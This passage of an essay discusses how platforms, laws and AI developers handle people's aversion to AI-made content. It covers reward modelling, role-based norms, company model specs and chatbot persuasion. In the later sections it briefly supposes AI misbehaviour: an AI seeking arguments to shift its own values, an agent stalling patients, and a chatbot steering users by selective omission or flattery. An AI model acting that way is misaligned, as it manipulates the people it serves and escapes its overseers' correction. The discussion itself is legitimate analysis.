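A platform can also put AI content in a separate feed or app. Meta did this with Vibes, and OpenAI's Sora app was a feed of AI videos, so people who opened either knew they would see AI content. Separation takes little effort from viewers, and no one has to detect AI content within the AI space. But it fails when people share the clips elsewhere. A video made in an AI app can turn up in a family group chat an hour later, perhaps as a screen recording that has lost the hidden mark identifying it as AI-generated.

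Some communities keep AI out. In January 2026 the music shop Bandcamp banned music generated wholly or in substantial part by AI. Listeners there who want human music no longer have to check each album. People who make AI music can sell it through many other outlets, so the ban does them fairly little harm.

Bandcamp's policy shows both difficulties with enforcement. The phrase "substantial part" leaves room for a singer to use AI to remove hiss from an old tape, but it isn't clear whether she could write and sing a song and have AI generate the band. Bandcamp also reserved the right to remove music on suspicion, so its staff don't have to prove that a musician used AI. A wrongly suspected drummer could send in her project files or film herself playing, which would put her in the same position as the Chinese artists on their livestreams. A musician with no recordings of the process would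 find it harder to show that the work was her own.

Communities can reduce these errors by asking for evidence before removing anything, but then moderators have to examine it. Moderators of a forum with 200 members can do this, and they probably know most of the members. Rednote, however, gets over nine million posts a day. Between January and April 2026, it dealt with more than a million cases of AI misconduct, including over 800,000 AI-run accounts, which is too many for moderators to examine the evidence in each case.

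### Legal bans

A legal ban is the hardest measure for users to avoid, so it needs to be justified by a problem that filters can't solve. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the EU's AI Act, meets this standard. Since 2 December it has prohibited AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits general systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

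The legislators justify the ban mainly as a way to protect the people depicted from harm and uphold their rights. The ban doesn't cover images made with the person's consent or cartoonish pictures of bodies. These exceptions would be odd if the aim were to spare the public's feelings, since many people find such images disgusting too.

Avoiding AI content doesn't protect people when the harm comes from others seeing it. If a man makes a fake nude of a colleague and sends it round the office, she can block him and install every filter on the market, but her coworkers will still have seen it. A reader who hates AI novels can choose not to read them, so a ban on those is much harder to defend.

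National bans still have gaps, as does China's labelling law. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 serves users abroad and leaves visible watermarks off by default. People in China can get around the law by using Seedance through a VPN, which disguises their location. Someone determined to break the EU's ban could probably find a foreign service too. The ban can still help by making such services harder to find and giving victims a law to cite.

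### What downloads and sales can show

AI products can attract users even when people say they dislike AI content. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report in surveys, from revealed preferences, which they show by what they choose. The two seemed to conflict in autumn 2025. People mocked Vibes when Meta launched it, but OpenAI's Sora app, which offered much the same thing, went to the top of the download charts.

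Sora's downloads show that many people were curious enough to try AI video when it was free and easy to get, but not that people who said they disliked it were lying. The people who mocked Vibes and the people who installed Sora may have been mostly different people. In a country with 100 million adults, an app could reach number one with two million downloads in a week, even if the other 98 million adults never downloaded it.

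Downloads also don't show what people enjoyed. Sora let people make clips as well as watch them, and someone could love making clips of their family without wanting to watch strangers' clips. To tell whether people liked the feed, we would need to know how many came back a month later and whether they watched clips or only made them. Sora's closure doesn't settle the question either, because generating video is expensive and a company might close an app that people liked if it cost too much per user.

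By contrast, AI-made 3D assets, the ready-made models of chairs and trees that game developers buy, reportedly sell poorly. Developers' aversion to AI content may explain this, but there are at least three other explanations. The models may be badly built, so that a chair looks fine but doesn't work when a character sits on it. Developers who are happy with an AI-made chair can generate their own instead of buying one. And developers who don't object to AI content themselves may expect trouble from players once they have to disclose it on Steam, in which case the poor sales reflect the players' aversion.

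Counting listings can also be misleading. Suppose AI assets make up 40% of a shop's listings but 10% of its sales. On average, each AI listing then sells a sixth as often as each human one. But if AI sellers upload six versions of every chair and human sellers upload one, each AI design may sell just as often as each human design.

A platform could get better evidence from its own filter. It could ask new users, in neutral words, whether they want to see AI content, and make both answers equally easy. The share who say no would show how many people avoid AI when doing so is free and easy. The platform could then charge a random group a small monthly fee for the filter and count how many keep it. Someone who says AI pictures are revolting but won't pay 50p to hide them may feel less strongly than she says, or may think she shouldn't have to pay. Both tests would measure only people's wish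 not to see AI content, so they could miss the objections of the Steam players who voted against games they loved, who might never switch the filter on.

### What opting out cannot fix

Filters don't stop people from suspecting that human-made work is AI-generated. Bazzaz and Cooper found that once players noticed several AI assets in a game, they began to doubt the rest, including parts that people had made. One reviewer thought that if the songs on the game's radio weren't by AI, a serial killer must have written them. If a musician did write them, she lost a listener because of someone else's AI images, and the listener lost the chance to enjoy the songs without doubting who made them.

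Hidden marks are of limited help to people who want to avoid AI content, because a missing mark doesn't prove that a person made something. If half of all pictures are by AI and 80% of those keep their marks, then 17% of unmarked pictures are by AI. If only 40% keep them, the figure is 38%. Marking human work might be better. California will extend its Act to makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders by 2028, which could help a photographer show that a picture came from a camera. Writing has no equivalent device, and nobody can tell from a typed page whether a person composed the words or copied them from a chatbot.

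Opting out also doesn't help people who object to something other than seeing AI content. Avoiding a model's images doesn't help an illustrator whose work was used to train it, and someone who lives beside a data centre will still hear its cooling fans if she stops using AI.

The human alternative may also become too expensive. Suppose a small firm of card writers costs £60,000 a year to run and has 3,000 customers, who each pay £20. If 2,000 of them switch to AI cards, the remaining 1,000 have to pay £60 each. Some will stop buying at that price, which raises it again for the others, and eventually the firm may close. A customer who objects to AI would then have nothing to buy, even though nobody has banned human-written cards or forced anyone to buy AI ones.

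Human-made work won't disappear everywhere. People still make furniture by hand, though factories make it for less, and some buyers prefer it because it is rare. But most people can't afford a handmade table. If human writing goes the same way, only people with money will be able to avoid AI, and a poorer widow who feels just as strongly will get the AI letter or none. A town could pay for a human writer, as Raz's view allows, but only while there are still writers to hire.

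## How AI systems should treat people's aversion to AI

A widow who can't afford a human letter writer has to accept whatever the AI does. The AI might ask the funeral director what he remembers about her husband, or it might invent a fond memory for the director to sign. The choice depends largely on how the developer trained the AI.

### What human ratings miss

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then often shows people pairs of answers to the same request and asks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

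The usual formula for training a reward model gives the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B as 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If 80 of 100 raters pick A, the reward model learns to score A about 1.39 higher than B. A language model trained heavily to maximize this score may then give answers like A almost every time, even though a fifth of the raters preferred B.

Suppose Leo asks an AI for a condolence letter to his friend Ruth, who hates AI writing. Answer A is a finished letter. Answer B asks Leo for a memory of the person who died and offers to help with his own draft. Suppose also that 80 out of 100 raters pick A. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that methods that learn from such choices usually treat people as noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose what they value more but make random errors.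 But very different groups of raters could produce the same split.

| What the raters are like | Split | Total gain from choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 prefer A by 1 unit, but each has a 20% chance of picking the wrong answer | 80–20 | +100 |
| 80 prefer A by 1 unit and 20 prefer B by 1 unit | 80–20 | +60 |
| 80 prefer A by 1 unit and 20 prefer B by 10 units | 80–20 | −120 |

In the bottom row, the finished letter does more harm than good, but the reward model gives it the same score in all three rows. Developers can ask raters how strongly they feel, but then people who feel strongly about everything would count for more.

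Ratings can also miss an objection to AI altogether. A rater may think that any letter written by AI is worse than any letter written by a person, but the developer only asks her to compare one AI answer with another. If she takes 3 points off both, the gap between them stays the same, and so does her choice. Her objection can affect her choice only when one answer contains less AI writing than the other, as B does here.

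A person who rates a model's answers during training has more influence if she dislikes how AI prose sounds than if she objects to its coming from an AI. The model will learn to avoid the stock phrases she marks down. That is good for people who dislike the writing itself, but it makes AI letters harder to recognise for people who object to their source.

Ruth has no say in any of this. The raters judge the letter as Leo might, without having to open it in the week of a funeral and then learn that it came from an AI. People who think using AI is morally wrong are also unlikely to take a job rating it. A developer could pay recently bereaved people to rate letters they might have received, some written by AI and some by people. Their ratings would show what recipients generally want, but not what Ruth in particular wants.

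### Preferences or standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a problem regardless of who does the rating. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that an AI is aligned with people when it satisfies their preferences, added together if there are many people. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking of those preferences leaves out the reasons.

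Ruth would rather have a clumsy note from Leo than a polished one from a chatbot. She may want his attention, in which case it would help if he supplied the memories and chose the words. Or she may think AI companies stole from writers, in which case she would object even to a chatbot correcting his spelling. An AI that knows only which note she prefers can't tell which reason she has. It also can't assume that a comforting enough note would make up for the chatbot's involvement, because people aren't always willing to trade one value off against another.

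Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with "normative standards appropriate to their social roles", which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A good human secretary drafts letters for her employer without telling the recipients. Most people accept this because they know it happens, but they would not accept a secretary who made up memories of the dead.

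This approach treats Ruth better than averaging does, because it takes into account what she could accept as well as what Leo wants. She would prefer that nobody used AI for condolences, though she could probably accept a rule that assistants may help with wording but may not invent memories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise current methods for confusing people's judgements about a particular norm with their overall preferences. A developer could act on this now by asking raters whether a letter is honest towards its recipient, rather than which letter they like.

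But nobody has held the negotiation. If every stakeholder had a veto, a few people who reject all AI could block every standard. If only reasonable objections counted, somebody would have to decide which ones were reasonable, and Rawls and Devlin would disagree. In practice, AI companies write the standards. OpenAI invites comments on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, so Ruth can complain about the standards but can't vote on them.

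### Should an AI discount a debunked aversion?

Kelly's argument that disgust is full of false alarms might seem to let an AI ignore people's disgust at AI. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss what arguments of this type imply for the values we give AI systems. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to beliefs shaped by natural selection.

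Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial and don't assume that they succeed. They argue that the arguments still matter to alignment because they can change how confident we should be in our values. If the plan is to combine everyone's preferences, a debunking argument might also affect which preferences are included. It might rule out preferences that come entirely from debunked beliefs about in-groups and out-groups. Or it might support including the preferences of digital minds. If people are biased against digital minds only because of how their ancestors cooperated, that bias is a poor reason to leave those preferences out.

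A debunking argument could at most show that Ruth's disgust is not evidence that AI letters are wrong. She would still have asked her friends not to send any. And if she came to dislike AI letters after receiving three identical ones, natural selection explains little of her dislike.

Debunking arguments can also apply to people's fondness for AI. Humans evolved in a world where anything that paid attention to them had a mind, so a chatbot's attentive replies may win more trust than they deserve. A company that used debunking arguments only against aversion would be choosing the ones that help its sales. Dale and Saad worry about a related danger, that an AI system might seek out debunking arguments that would change its own values in a direction it prefers.

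They think an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, and responding well wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous one safe. An AI that learns to give up prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts might discard people's special concern for friends and family for the same reason. Similarly, an AI that learned to explain away people's aversion to AI writing might also learn to explain away their objections to AI surveillance.

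Dale and Saad's tentative solution is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. In their toy version, developers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The developers give them fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with any moral truth. The members then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. If any member votes no, the parliament does nothing and passes the test.

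The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each has an independent 10% chance of falling for a bad argument, all three fall for it one time in a thousand. If they share a flaw from their common training, the chance of all three falling for it could be close to 10%. A parliament of three copies of one model therefore protects poorly, and Dale and Saad suggest also varying the members' design and training data.

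A parliament could sensibly decide whether models should start giving less weight to recipients' objections. The common-sense member might vote no, and nothing would change. But because a parliament errs towards inaction, it is less useful when the current policy is the problem. If models already ignore people like Ruth, it will let them continue. It also has no neutral option when Leo is waiting for his letter, since writing it may upset Ruth and refusing lets him down. Dale and Saad designed their parliament for powerful systems and catastrophic mistakes, and they accept that an assistant that can significantly affect only its user might properly follow that user's preferences. A letter-writing assistant falls between these cases because it also affects whoever opens the letter.

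### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its model Claude. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when a business has given it another name and personality. As The Decoder reports, Claude should weigh instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Other people can't give Claude orders, but Anthropic still wants it to care about their wellbeing and be honest with them. If Claude negotiates for a buyer, for example, it doesn't represent the seller but shouldn't lie to him. On contested moral and political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and be professionally reticent about its own opinions.

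OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about (*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, Newsroom America, 2026), which would rule out an agent claiming to be a person. Care includes attending to "the circumstances of those affected" and following relevant social norms, so it covers people like Ruth. But the rule about social norms is a default, and users can explicitly override principles at the user level (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz, 2026), so Ruth's protection may depend on Leo.

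Following social norms is also hard while people are still arguing about what they are. Nobody has settled whether it is rude to send a friend an AI-written condolence letter, and Willison's rule against sharing unreviewed output is about as close as anyone has come to an etiquette. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several different principles lead to the same answer, which makes the examples little help in difficult cases. Ruth's case is difficult because her wishes conflict with Leo's.

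OpenAI treats objectivity as a strong default for its models on contested questions. According to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), users and developers can ask the model to take a side, but it shouldn't choose one by guessing what they would like to hear. So if someone seems to hate AI, the model shouldn't express the same view just to please them.

These documents set out how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. When OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

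### A condolence letter for a friend who hates AI text

Leo has told the chatbot that Ruth hates AI writing, but he still wants the letter. Someone who agrees with Kass would treat her aversion as a sign that something is wrong, and Midgley would ask what it is. The most likely answer is that a condolence letter matters because a friend sat down and thought about her loss. The chatbot can address that by asking Leo what he remembers and building the letter around his reply.

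Nussbaum would give no weight to Ruth's disgust as such, but that doesn't make it acceptable for Leo to mislead a grieving friend. If he lets her believe that he wrote every word, she also has a complaint that other people can check.

For a welfarist, much depends on whether Ruth finds out. Suppose the letter comforts her by 10 units if she never learns who wrote it and hurts her by 40 if she does. The letter does her good on average only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. Leo probably can't estimate that chance, and Ruth is suspicious of much of what she reads. A welfarist who counts preferences would object to the letter whether or not she finds out. Even Dworkin would count Ruth's preference, because it concerns her own mail and so isn't an external preference.

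Ruth may decide what she wants to receive, but she has no authority over how Leo writes at home. They can settle what they owe each other as friends without a public vote. A developer should hesitate before settling it for them with a rule that applies to millions of friendships.

This suggests that the chatbot should mention the conflict once, offer to help Leo write his own letter, and then accept his decision. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI takes a similar position on an angry email. The model can point out that the user may regret sending it, but a model that privately decides what people really want is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". Refusing to write the letter would be hard on a man who has dyslexia or is too upset to find the words.

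It would be different if Leo asked for a closing line saying that he wrote the letter without any help from AI. The chatbot should leave that line out because it would deceive Ruth about the thing she cares about. Anthropic's honesty rules aren't the reason, since they mainly cover what Claude itself sincerely asserts, and this would be Leo's assertion. The chatbot can write the rest of the letter and tell Leo why it left the line out.

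### Someone who asks for a human

Suppose Leo also has a leaking boiler. He tells an AI agent to find a plumber, and the agent phones one. She says she would rather talk to a person.

She may have noticed a real problem. She can't be sure that Leo will honour a price the agent agrees to, and if the agent has misunderstood the leak, she will waste her morning. Or she may simply dislike machines that talk. Kelly could then call her reaction a false alarm, but she could still hang up, as she could on a salesman whose voice annoyed her, because people don't have to justify whom they talk to on their own phone.

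A welfarist should consider all the calls an agent makes, not just one. Each call costs almost nothing to make, so an agent may call 500 plumbers to find the cheapest. If each call takes two minutes, the agent uses almost 17 hours of other people's time to save Leo perhaps one hour. Plumbers would then have good reason to dislike such calls, even if every agent were pleasant to talk to. A developer could limit the number of calls, which would help all plumbers, including those who don't object to AI.

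So the agent should tell the plumber that it is an AI acting for Leo, stop trying to book, and give Leo her number. Article 50 of the EU AI Act already requires AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious. But if the agent says it is an AI and then carries on with its questions, it has still ignored her request for a human.

Leo may have his own reason to rely on the agent. If he can't speak, the agent could explain that and offer to continue by text, with Leo typing the answers himself. A plumber can refuse calls from agents, but a benefits office that refused them all might shut out people who have no other way to call, so it owes them another way to reach it.

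The duty is stronger when an institution's AI agent phones someone. If a hospital's agent calls a patient about her test results and she asks for a nurse, the hospital should find her one because it has taken on her care. If no nurse is free until Thursday, the agent should say so rather than keep her talking until she gives up. A hospital that counts a call as a success whenever the patient doesn't reach a nurse would be training its agent to stall patients this way.

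### "Is my disgust at AI irrational?"

Ruth might one day ask a chatbot this question. To give a useful answer, the chatbot would first ask what disgusts her, since distorted faces, stolen artwork and letters that no person wrote call for different replies. It could then explain that disgust often misleads people but can also draw attention to reasons they haven't yet put into words, and that philosophers disagree about how much it proves. It should add that she can turn off AI pictures without having to justify her disgust, just as someone who hates coriander can leave it off their plate.

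The chatbot is badly placed to judge, though, because the company that trained it earns more if people feel less aversion to AI. If the chatbot tells her that her disgust is irrational, she can apply Dale and Saad's example of the pill. The verdict may be right, but a company with a stake in it shaped the process that produced it, so hearing it from the chatbot gives her little reason to believe it. The chatbot may have excellent arguments, and she should check them with somebody who doesn't profit from AI.

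OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Anthropic tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people. These commitments are worth having, but Ruth can't see whether training has made the chatbots behave this way. A chatbot could also be biased against AI, because one that tends to please its users may agree with her that AI is revolting.

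Researchers could test the chatbot for bias by asking it about disgust at its own maker's products and at a rival's, keeping the other details the same, and checking whether it is more likely to call the first irrational. This wouldn't detect a bias in favour of AI in general, so they could also compare its answers with those of philosophers and psychologists who have no money in the industry. Meanwhile, the chatbot can at least tell Ruth that it and its maker have an interest in what she concludes.

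### When an answer becomes steering

The chatbot's interest matters more because the chatbot could change Ruth's mind. Conversations with AI can shift people's political views, and her question invites a conversation about AI. Aversion to AI may be harder to shift than a political opinion, particularly when it is a moral conviction, or easier when it is a vague dislike that someone has never had to defend. Until somebody tests this, developers should assume that their models could talk many people out of their aversion.

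Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this sort of influence is unavoidable. People's preferences change as they act, use tools and even answer questions about what they prefer, so an AI that serves preferences also helps to form them. If Ruth hates AI letters, the system can satisfy her by sending none or by getting her to like them, and a developer who measures only satisfaction would count even the second as a success.

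Kanwal and Tran want influence to leave people with values they endorse on reflection, rest on good evidence and stay within limits on manipulation. Reflective endorsement is a weak safeguard by itself, because people persuaded by a chatbot will usually be glad they were, even if its arguments were bad. It is better to get their agreement beforehand. The chatbot could ask Ruth whether she wants help working out what she thinks or to hear the best case against her view.

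Some people do want to lose their aversion to AI. An illustrator whose studio now uses it might ask a chatbot to help her get over her revulsion, much as a trainee surgeon has to get used to blood, and the chatbot would be helping her by arguing with her. It would not be helping her if the studio had secretly told it to persuade staff to accept AI, because even if its arguments were the same, she would not know what it was trying to do.

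A chatbot can also steer someone without saying anything false. Suppose it gives Ruth five true facts about how disgust misleads people, says nothing about Midgley or artists' consent, and then offers to make her a picture. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. A good check is whether the chatbot could tell her what it left out, and why, without her feeling tricked. Offering the picture is clearly wrong, since she had just said that such pictures disgust her.

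A chatbot's influence is more serious than an opinionated friend's because of its scale. A friend who persuades Ruth changes one mind, and her other friends will have different opinions, but a popular chatbot may push millions of people the same way. If the public then objects less to AI content, treating that as evidence that the content is harmless would count one chatbot's argument many times over. Devlin wanted lawmakers to respect only feeling that nobody had manufactured, and they should apply the same test to the absence of feeling. If most residents ask a chatbot about AI condolence letters in the week before the town votes on them, the council can count the ballots fairly and still not know what the residents would have decided without the chatbot.
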